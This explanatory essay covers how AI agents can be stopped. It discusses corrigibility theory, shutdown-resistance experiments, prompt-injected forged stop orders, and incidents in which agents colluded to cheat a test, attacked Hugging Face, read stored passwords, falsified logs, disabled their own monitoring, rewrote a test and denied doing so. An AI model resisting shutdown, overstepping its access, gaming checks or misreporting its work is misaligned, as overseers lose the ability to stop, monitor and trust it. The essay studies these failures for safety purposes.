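In an orderly halt, the agent would finish or undo the current batch and start no more, leaving every record in exactly one place. The standard database tool for this is a *transaction*, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. If the power goes off halfway through one, the database discards the unfinished changes when it restarts. An ordinary transaction covers only one database, and this job involves two, so the agent should also keep a log of finished batches.

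Even then the company isn't in a safe end state, because the website can't find the records of nearly half its customers. Somebody has to copy those records back, which takes about another half hour at the same speed, and restore the missing zeros. It would be unwise to give that job to the agent that lost them. A simple program that engineers have tested beforehand would be a better choice.

Whether to wait for an orderly halt depends on how fast the agent is doing harm. Let r be the harm it does per second, t the extra seconds an orderly halt takes, and K the extra cost of cleaning up after an instant one. Waiting is better if

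r × t < K

If an engineer needs four hours, at $100 an hour, to sort out the broken batch, K is $400. The agent moves 250 records a second. If a damaged postcode costs one cent to repair, r is at most $2.50, and waiting up to 160 seconds is worthwhile. If the agent were instead publishing the records on the open internet, at a cost of $10 each, r would be $2,500, and waiting even a fifth of a second would cost more than it saved.

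An orderly halt also needs the agent's cooperation, which an instant halt doesn't. Linux and similar operating systems have a signal for each. The first is a request to finish, which lets the program tidy up before it exits. The second ends the program and can't be caught or ignored. Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run software in data centres, waits 30 seconds by default between the two. An agent's operator could do the same, with a shorter wait where the possible harm is greater.

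Project Pluto's engineers faced a similar problem. Shutting down the reactor would not have put the missile anywhere safe, so a recall also needed a place for the missile to end up. The best anyone proposed was the deep ocean.

A database move can be designed with a much better place to stop. The agent could copy all the records while leaving the old database untouched and in use, and then wait. A person would check the copy before ordering the switch to the new database, and the company would keep the old records for weeks afterward. A halt at any moment before the switch would waste only the copying. The order to switch works like the order to proceed at a bomber's fail-safe point, because without it the website keeps using the old database. This design requires the company to store everything twice for a time and carry over any changes that customers make during the copying.

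### Stop controls in products on sale

Of the 30 agents on the market that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others act without supervision but have no documented way to do this: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The remaining six fall into neither group.

Existing controls can be crude. On some business platforms, a customer's only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A firm with one faulty agent among 50 would have to halt the 49 good ones too, so its managers would probably hesitate. Two of the five browser-based agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, give the user no easy way to intervene between sending a request and seeing the result. Those agents can click through web pages on the user's behalf, so users would often benefit from being able to interrupt them.

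Detection is weak in many products too. Twelve of the 30 provide no usage monitoring, or only notify customers when they reach their limit. On several business platforms, agents start by themselves when an email arrives or a database changes, so an agent may go wrong with nobody watching.

Staufer and colleagues based these figures on public documents and some correspondence with developers. They did not test the products, so they may have missed stop buttons that are undocumented, and some of the documented ones may not work. Only four of the companies gave substantive comments. The survey describes agents as they were on 31 December 2025, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, and agents have changed a great deal since. Nobody working on the survey timed a stop or checked what it left running, which is what a buyer would most want to know.

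According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, users can interrupt a task at any point, pause it, ask for a summary of progress, or stop it entirely and receive partial results. The summary is useful in a case like the database move, because the person taking over needs to know how far the agent got. In businesses, administrators have some of the control. Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, and a company that doesn't want them has to opt out.

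### Models that nobody can withdraw

OpenAI can withdraw a model from every customer because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. The developer of an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, gives up that power. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that a month later the model was only about three months behind the best closed models.

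The weights are files of numbers that can be run without contacting Moonshot, so there is no control channel for a stop order and no central server to switch off. Moonshot could delete the files from its own pages, but that would affect only people who hadn't downloaded them yet. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in a little over two hours. Moonshot could also change the licence for later downloads, but that wouldn't stop any copy from running.

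Whoever runs an agent on an open-weight model can stop it by ending its process, revoking its keys or unplugging the computer. But nobody can withdraw the model everywhere at once, so if someone discovers a serious flaw, each user has to decide separately whether to stop using it.

In November 2026, the chairs of two US congressional committees jointly reported on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The chairs consider these derived models far harder to trace than a piece of equipment, and write that replacing them "can take months of work".

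Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported the warning with a longer estimate of several years and billions of dollars. In the report's foreword, those figures describe earlier technology, such as the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. The chairs fear that AI will follow the same pattern, so the longer estimate may prove right for the economy as a whole. But even the shorter estimate assumes that a company knows it has the model and wants to remove it. A criminal with a copy has no reason to cooperate. The chairs cite reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions that autumn used a tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

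There is also a good case for open release. The chairs themselves acknowledged, in a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that these models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone. Independent researchers can study the weights directly. Because nobody can withdraw the model, a business that depends on it is safe from a supplier's price changes and a government's shutdown order. The chairs recommend building an American alternative rather than giving up on open weights, and Congress has been considering a bill to promote American open-source models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

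The risk of releasing a new model depends largely on what it would let the most dangerous user do that they couldn't do already. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives, another release adds little risk. The first model to cross a dangerous threshold is riskier to release because its developer can't take it back after discovering the danger.

As with a ballistic missile, the owner has to exercise control before launch. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The reduction is modest, and anyone with the weights can train the model further. The House chairs estimate that stripping the safeguards from a model by Zhipu, another Chinese company, costs a few thousand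 dollars in computing.

A developer can also offer a model only through its own servers at first and publish the weights later. If testers or customers find something alarming before then, the developer can still withdraw it. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, which gave it 12 days to withdraw the model before publishing the weights.

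## Would an AI system accept an order to stop?

An orderly halt works only if the agent cooperates. The missile receiver in Frankel's design automatically acts on the right code, but a capable AI agent can work out that it won't reach its goal if it stops. It could therefore receive a genuine order with a valid code and still find a reason not to accept it.

Operators can end a process or cut the power without the model's agreement, but only on machines they control, so it still matters whether the model obeys an order to stop.

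### Why obeying may not pay

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its usual name. They call an AI system *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must not deceive them, it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any new system it builds must be corrigible too. Their reason for expecting trouble goes like this:

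1. An agent chooses the action that it expects to score best on its goal.
2. For almost any goal, it can score higher by continuing than by stopping.
3. An action that makes a stop less likely therefore raises its expected score, unless the action costs too much.
4. A capable enough agent will find such actions, and misleading the people in charge may be one of them.

An agent whose only goal is to sort invoices has a reason to keep running even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't sort invoices once it is switched off.

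Soares and colleagues proved that the obvious remedy, rewarding the agent for obeying, can easily fail because the reward is too small or too large. Suppose an agent's work is worth 10 points if nobody stops it, and there is a 40% chance that somebody will. By giving up 1 point of work, it can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Let c be the reward for shutting down when someone presses the button.

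| What the agent does | Chance of a stop | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 40% | 6 + 0.4c |
| Makes a stop less likely | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Makes a stop more likely | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9c |

If c is below 7, the agent does best by preventing the stop. If c is above 10.2, it does best by provoking one, which could be dangerous because the surest way to make people press the button may be to do something alarming. In between, the agent leaves the button alone. But this safe range shrinks as the agent loses fewer points by manipulation. If it loses 0.1 points instead of 1, the range runs only from 9.7 to 10.02. The range also moves whenever the agent's prospects change, so a reward that was right when it was set may later be wrong.

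Soares and colleagues therefore examined a reward that adjusts itself, based on Stuart Armstrong's method of *utility indifference*. An agent that shuts down on command receives the same score it would have expected if nobody had pressed the shutdown button. It then has no reason to give up any of its score to change the chance of being stopped, and it shuts down when ordered to.

The method has a serious gap, though, because the agent won't give up anything to keep its off-switch working, either. If it is writing control software for construction machinery and can save a minute by leaving out the stop function, it will. It could also neglect the off-switches of any helpers it starts.

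The agent also plans as though nobody will ever press its shutdown button, so it would arrange its own shutdown whenever things went badly. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 points on heads and nothing on tails, so that waiting for the result is worth 5. If the agent builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. Because the agent plans only for the case where the button stays unpressed, it values this plan at 10.

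Soares and colleagues didn't think penalties for deception would help, because the agent would still have a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalties didn't cover. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heater.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown needs more premises than its supporters have supplied. An agent may have many goals, and respect for human wishes may be one that outweighs the rest. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops the food when asked. Some formal results also assume that training puts no limits on what a system will do in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad finds this implausible for current models, since a model that has learned not to steal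 garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks resistance is inevitable. It doesn't show whether a particular system has learned to value obedience enough, and nobody can settle that by argument alone.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a machine that would have a positive reason to keep its off-switch. They imagined a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

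A human who judges correctly allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)]

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. That is never less than the value of acting, E[U], or the value of switching off, 0.

For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and dropping the action yields 0. Deferring to the human yields 6 on average, because the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The robot gains from the off-switch because it learns from an order to stop that the action was bad.

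The game assumes that every stop order arrives and that nobody else can send one. The following extension, which is an illustration and not a result from the paper, drops both assumptions. If genuine stops fail with probability b, the bad action sometimes goes ahead, and deferring yields

6 − 4b

Even if every stop fails, this is 2, the same as acting. A robot that wants to do what is best therefore loses nothing by waiting for orders on an unreliable channel. Forgery is different. If an attacker stops good actions with probability f, deferring yields

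6(1 − f)

which beats acting only while f is below 2/3. With both problems together, deferring is better only if f < (2/3)(1 − b). So if half of all genuine stops get lost, forged stops on a third of good actions are enough to make deferring no better than acting. A forger can thus do more than halt useful work, because frequent forgeries give even a well-meaning machine a reason to bypass its off-switch. Authenticated codes, like those in Frankel's design, help to remove that reason.

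People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off-switch. If the human in the numerical example makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields 6 − 10e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4. The robot's own best guess is wrong 40% of the time, so it should defer to anyone who is wrong less often.

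A confident robot is much harder to correct. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting yields 9.8 and deferring to a perfect human yields 9.9. It will therefore defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time, and it will no longer defer if about 1% of good actions draw forged stop orders. Refusing to defer is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but an overconfident robot will ignore people when it needs their correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion and add that too little confidence makes a machine ineffective.

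Later work has mostly reinforced this worry. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a machine loses its incentive to obey because programmers made errors in its model of human values. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, a machine will keep its off-switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

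Uncertainty alone isn't enough to make a machine accept an order to stop, because it can be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagined a machine that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would study people to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

### Learning from interruptions

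In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a different danger, that a system may learn to avoid interruptions during its training. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong showed that if people limit how often they interrupt, some learning methods still arrive at the behaviour they would have learned without interruptions. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) name Q-learning and a modified version of SARSA as two such *safely interruptible* methods.

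Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for taking a parcel across a yard and 6 for an indoor delivery. People stop half of its yard trips because cars are passing, and it earns nothing for those. Ordinary SARSA learns from what happened next, so it values a yard trip at 5 and the robot chooses indoor deliveries. In effect, the robot has learned to avoid the people who stop it. Q-learning values each step by the best possible continuation, even if the robot was stopped before taking it, so it still values a yard trip at 10.

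Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions during training from teaching an agent to avoid being stopped. A capable agent could still work out for itself that a stop would leave its task unfinished, and developers mostly train language models with other methods.

### Agents that don't care when they stop

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has proposed training agents to be neutral about when they shut down. Such an agent would have preferences between possible runs of the same length, measured from start to shutdown, but none between runs of different lengths. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Between two ten-hour runs, it always picks the one with more paperclips. Between a ten-hour run and a twenty-hour run, it picks at random, however many more paperclips the longer one yields.

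This lack of preference is sturdier than the balanced rewards that Soares and colleagues studied, where a small change in the agent's prospects is enough to make it favor one outcome. Thornley compares it to choosing ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always take mint with chips over plain mint. Improving the mint doesn't make them prefer it to pistachio. Thornley wants an agent that would have no preference between a shorter life and a longer one, however much either was improved.

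With some further assumptions, Thornley proves that such an agent acts as if it could not change its chance of being shut down at any given moment. Suppose the agent will make 5 paperclips if someone stops it early and 20 if someone stops it late, with equal chances. It can raise the chance of a late stop to 90% by giving up one paperclip. An agent that maximises its expected total gives up the paperclip, because doing so raises that total from 12.5 to 17.5. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities. It keeps the paperclip because giving it up would leave it with one fewer whether the stop came early or late.

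Cullen and colleagues, who include Thornley, train this behaviour by putting an agent through the same small game 32 times without letting it remember earlier rounds. The agent moves around a grid and collects coins, and it can press a button that delays its shutdown. A coin earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, a is how many times it has already chosen that length, i is the round number, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is 0.9. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in the first round, choosing it again multiplies its reward by about 0.95, while switching to the short one multiplies it by about 1.05. Because the agent can't remember what it chose last time, its best policy is to choose at random.

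Cullen and colleagues tested agents trained this way in new grids, comparing each run with the best possible run of the same length. The agents collected 11% or 18% more of the available coins than conventionally trained ones, depending on the algorithm. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 500 multiple-choice questions in which the model could pay to make a later shutdown more likely. Training cut the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. For both models, the share of questions on which paying was the most likely answer fell from more than half to less than 1%.

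These results show that the training carries over to a new kind of question, but a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence its shutdown, and the 30% rate is still far from zero. Picking an answer from a list is also much simpler than working for hours with real tools. And the training generalized too broadly in Llama, which became reluctant to influence its shutdown even when it had nothing to lose by doing so.

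Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality makes agents less useful. A neutral agent presses the delay button only half the time, even when pressing it would let the agent reach a hundred more coins. The measure of usefulness misses this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness, but an agent would have to prefer longer runs to score well on that measure.

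The proposal also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't start helper agents if that looks useful, as one of its defenders conceded in the online discussion of the later version. But exact copies would share the original's neutrality, and a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to start helpers secretly.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) and suggest making shutdown the agent's own goal. People would get useful work from the agent by making shutdown the reward for it. If the agent escaped their control and reached its off-switch, it would shut itself down and do no more harm. But if it couldn't reach the switch, it might threaten people to make them press it, which is the same problem that appears when c is too large in the table above.

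### The maths-problem experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research published the best-known test of whether current models resist being shut down. By Thorstad's account, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 leading models to solve maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request for a problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

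At that point, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. When the user's message included an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the instruction was to comply even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when the model was told that this instruction overrode all others.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a different result for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. Palisade also varied whether the instruction appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, which may explain the difference. If so, the same sentence had opposite effects depending on where it appeared. Palisade's researchers said that unclear instructions and a survival drive were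 both possible explanations but couldn't fully account for the resistance.

Researchers at Google DeepMind thought unclear instructions explained most of it. Their paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar test of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions.

| Instructions to Gemini | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance word about shutdown | 7% |
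| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's rates, because Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if Gemini only looked around briefly first. The clearer instructions also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes stopped responding as a way of accepting a shutdown. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, over 500 runs. But the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% after 1,000 runs without a failure, which would matter for a company running a million agents.

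Gemini's written reasoning supports the explanation. In a third of the runs in which it didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With an advance warning, Gemini complied more often, but the same possibility came up in 89% of the runs in which it still didn't comply. The researchers concluded that the test shows a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and gives little evidence about whether models value their own survival.

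Critics in the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* replied that this was hardly reassuring. They argued that models that resist being stopped so they can finish a task are doing what theorists had predicted, and that instructions can't anticipate every case. One critic added that the earlier warning had not been very ambiguous, and that a student who had agreed to hand over their pen if asked during a quiz would not normally hide it. One of the researchers answered that Gemini treated the situation more like an escape room, where a threat to end the game early might be a clue.

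Both sides have a point. A misunderstanding can do as much damage as a survival drive, but the two need different remedies. Better wording can fix a misunderstanding, while an agent with a lasting aim of its own might follow its instructions only until they conflicted with that aim.

Other experiments suggest that conflicting instructions don't explain everything. Another commenter pointed to an Anthropic study in which most models acted to prevent their replacement even though they had no assigned goal that clashed with the company's. The researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the setup. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports experiments at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which models tried to protect other models from shutdown. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that their prompts had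 not stressed the importance of completing a task. That is hard to reconcile with a Google DeepMind finding, described in the same article, that resistance and sabotage almost disappeared when researchers removed such language. If the Berkeley and Santa Cruz result holds outside the laboratory, an operator who stops one agent may also have to watch the others working with it.

Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer a danger of catastrophe from Palisade's experiment. The experiment used only one task, resistance in that task caused no serious harm, and most of the persistent resistance came from one of the 13 models. A larger study published a few months after Thorstad's paper tested stop orders in a much wider range of tasks.

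### Stopping agents in the middle of ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop orders into recordings of agents at work. They took 50 tasks each from two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 real developers' sessions from a collection called SWE-chat. They cut each recording at ten points and tried six kinds of order at each point, from a plain request to stop to a warning that the budget was running out. With seven models, that made 63,000 tests.

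When ordered to stop, the model could comply, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the order's digital signature, which would show whether the order came from the trusted operator. Biyani and colleagues counted postponing, refusing or continuing to work as failures. The average failure rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench.

They also gave some of the orders as plain text, with no way to check who had sent them. On Terminal-Bench, they hid forged stop orders in files and data that the agent would read during its task, again without a signature check, and counted it as a failure if the agent obeyed them.

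| Model, on Terminal-Bench | Failed to obey, signature check available | Failed to obey, no check | Obeyed a forged stop, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

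Without a signature check, the models that obeyed genuine orders most readily also tended to obey forged ones, and those that rejected the most forgeries also ignored genuine orders. DeepSeek came closest to an exception. The Strategic Air Command worried about the same trade-off, and a way to check the sender eases it. With a signature check, Fable 5 went from ignoring nearly a quarter of genuine orders to ignoring none in 3,000 tests. The forgery figures are rough because each model faced only 32 attempts, and a determined attacker would write more convincing orders.

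The check didn't always lead models to stop. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave for carrying on was that the order looked suspicious. Most of those cases came from Qwen, and few involved the check. Other models confirmed that an order was genuine and still didn't stop. On SWE-chat, this happened in roughly 180 of 21,000 tests, about 61% of failures. In one case, Kimi verified a stop order and then postponed stopping because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". After a warning about the token budget, a limit on how much text it could process, Kimi wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

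Some of these failures were harmless slips. In nearly a fifth of the failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop without asking for more time, but chose the option to postpone. In the tests without a signature check, in 77% of failures the agent went on with its task without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watches only for refusals would miss most of them.

If agents fail independently, all the agents in a group of 40 will stop in only 23% of cases at the average Terminal-Bench failure rate of 3.6%, and in 89% of cases at GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of 0.3%. An operator could repeat the order, but Biyani and colleagues recorded the response to only one order in each test, so it isn't clear how much repetition would help.

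Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The judges' estimates averaged over 90% for both sets of programming tasks, but 79% for SWE-chat, close to the 81% for transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat failure rates are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary programming work, though the tested models may be better than the judges at spotting a test.

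The tests leave out some of the resistance that theorists worry about most. Researchers blocked the agents' commands, so a reply agreeing to stop doesn't prove that a running system would have shut down. The order conflicted only with the agents' current tasks, and a goal learned in training might produce stronger resistance. Thornley, one of the study's researchers, has long argued that agents might try to influence whether an order comes at all. In these tests the order always came, so an agent that would have persuaded its operator never to send one could still get a perfect score.

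## What if an attacker, or the AI system itself, can reach the stop control?

The missile receiver in Frankel's design accepted only one kind of message, and the missile couldn't alter the command post that sent it. By contrast, an AI agent reads emails, files and web pages that strangers wrote, and it may have a login to the computers its supervisors use to watch it.

| Threat | What goes wrong with an AI agent | Counterpart in missiles |
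|---|---|---|
| Blocked stop | An attacker or a fault takes down the server that sends stop orders | Jamming, or the low voltage that disabled the Snark's destruct system |
| Forged stop | Someone with a stolen administrator's password halts every agent | A stolen destruct code |
| Prompt injection | The agent takes a stranger's text for an order | None |
| Access to the supervisors' machines | The agent changes the alarms, the records or the off-switch | None |

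*Prompt injection* is text that an attacker puts where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It can work because a language model receives both its operator's orders and the contents of a web page as text. An attacker might forge a stop by adding a line to an invoice saying that the operator has cancelled the job. The line might instead say that any later request to stop is only a test, which could lead the agent to ignore a genuine one. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, some models obeyed forged stops when they had no way to check signatures.

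A missile's receiver monitors a radio frequency for a number, and nothing on the ground below can be mistaken for that number. A drone that follows a faked navigation signal is a closer parallel to an AI system, because false data changes where it goes, but the fake signal can't make the drone ignore its pilot.

### How the July agents were halted

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, ran in isolated environments with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI invited to investigate, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and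 about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat. Many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among them.

No single order stopped them.

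| Date | Who acted | What happened | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | They traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop | The test |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | They took the package store offline and revoked the agents' credentials | Testing, which resumed on 7 July |
| 12 July | Unknown | A large share of the runs ended at the same moment | Other runs |
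| 13 July | Hugging Face | It cut the agents off from its systems | Agents inside OpenAI |
| 19 July | OpenAI's incident responders | They began stopping the test's runs | The models behind the agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI | It blocked new launches of the test | The models behind the agents |
| 23 July | OpenAI | It reported that it had shut down all work with the research models involved | One version, which it found and shut down on 29 July |

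On 27 June people had noticed the problem and could have stopped the test, but they judged it unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. When the test was halted on 5 July, OpenAI treated the problem as a flaw in the package store. It rebuilt the store, blocked the weak points it had found and resumed testing, but agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

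The halt on 12 July did the most to weaken the attack, but it may not have been a response to the attack. It ended the runs of every central coordinator that METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the agents had found little of use there. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. They belonged to two batches with different starting times, which suggests a common cause and not just agents running out of budget.

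Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems without knowing whose agents were behind it. Its monitoring uses language models to pick out important security signals, according to SecurityBrief UK. The company closed the way in, removed the attacker's foothold and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and on 20 July it found evidence that its agents might be responsible.

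By then agents had also attacked OpenAI's own computers. The company's security monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to interfere with the monitoring. Agents also took over parts of the running test, including connections that other agents were using. METR's investigation didn't cover 19 July, so this part relies on OpenAI's account.

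After the runs were stopped, responders still had to end six programs the agents had started, remove 22 administrator accounts they had created, and disable 311 parts of the package store they had used for messages. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Four days later, ten days after the alert, it found another version from the same family still running.

OpenAI has since adopted a default for when its staff can't decide. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds. On that timetable, the runs of 19 July would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored passwords. But the timetable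 only helps if the alert is rated severe enough.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October did not get the top rating. Both involved agents doing routine programming inside the company. The first happened on 3 October, and OpenAI discovered the second on 6 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Zorz (2026) gives the fullest account in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

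In the first case, a researcher had told an agent not to post in Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent first decided that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts, but then reversed that decision and had a helper agent empty the alerts' recipient list. The monitor kept recording problems, but no human heard about them.

In the second, an agent had an explicit instruction never to disable the monitor. When it handed the job to a helper, it loosened the requirement to "as appropriate", and both agents read that as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced the software test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

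Zorz reports that neither run stopped automatically and that neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately. Neither Zorz nor ABC News describes anyone halting the agents by hand. The second agent had already told its user that the work was done. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). In those cases OpenAI could still watch the agent, but not the software it had launched.

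OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation. The agents may have followed their instructions too zealously, or they may have had some tendency to evade monitoring. The shutdown experiments are ambiguous in the same way. The distinction matters a great deal for training but less for the design of the control channel, because either kind of agent can silence an alarm only if it has permission to edit the alarm's settings.

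### Keeping the agent away from the controls

The obvious defence is to take that permission away. The monitor's settings, the list of people it alerts and the stop control should belong to an account that no agent can use. The system that launches software should not run anything without a working monitor. OpenAI's first remedy was to specifically instruct an AI reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. Its plan to automatically stop work that isn't adequately monitored looks stronger, because it doesn't depend on a reviewer recognising each attempt.

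The separation has to extend to shared services. The July agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a package store that did, and on 19 July they got from the store into the computer it ran on. A stop control on the same computers, protected by the same passwords, would have been within reach. OpenAI now puts high-risk work behind two independent layers of network controls and bars it from changing its own network boundaries. Such separation slows ordinary engineering, because a programmer with a good reason to change a monitor has to ask another team.

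Records of what an AI system does need the same protection as the stop control, since people can't stop what they don't notice. METR found that agents had falsified the recorded results of some actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, though METR couldn't rule out subtler falsifications. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one the agents falsified.

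#### Signed orders

A *digital signature* protects against forged orders. The operator signs each order with a private key, and the machine checks it with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. In Frankel's design the missile held a copy of the secret code, so a thief could steal it from either the missile or the sender. With signatures, a thief who steals the machine's key still can't forge an order. Each order should also name the agent, expire, and carry a number that the machine accepts only once, or an attacker could record a genuine stop order and send it again a month later.

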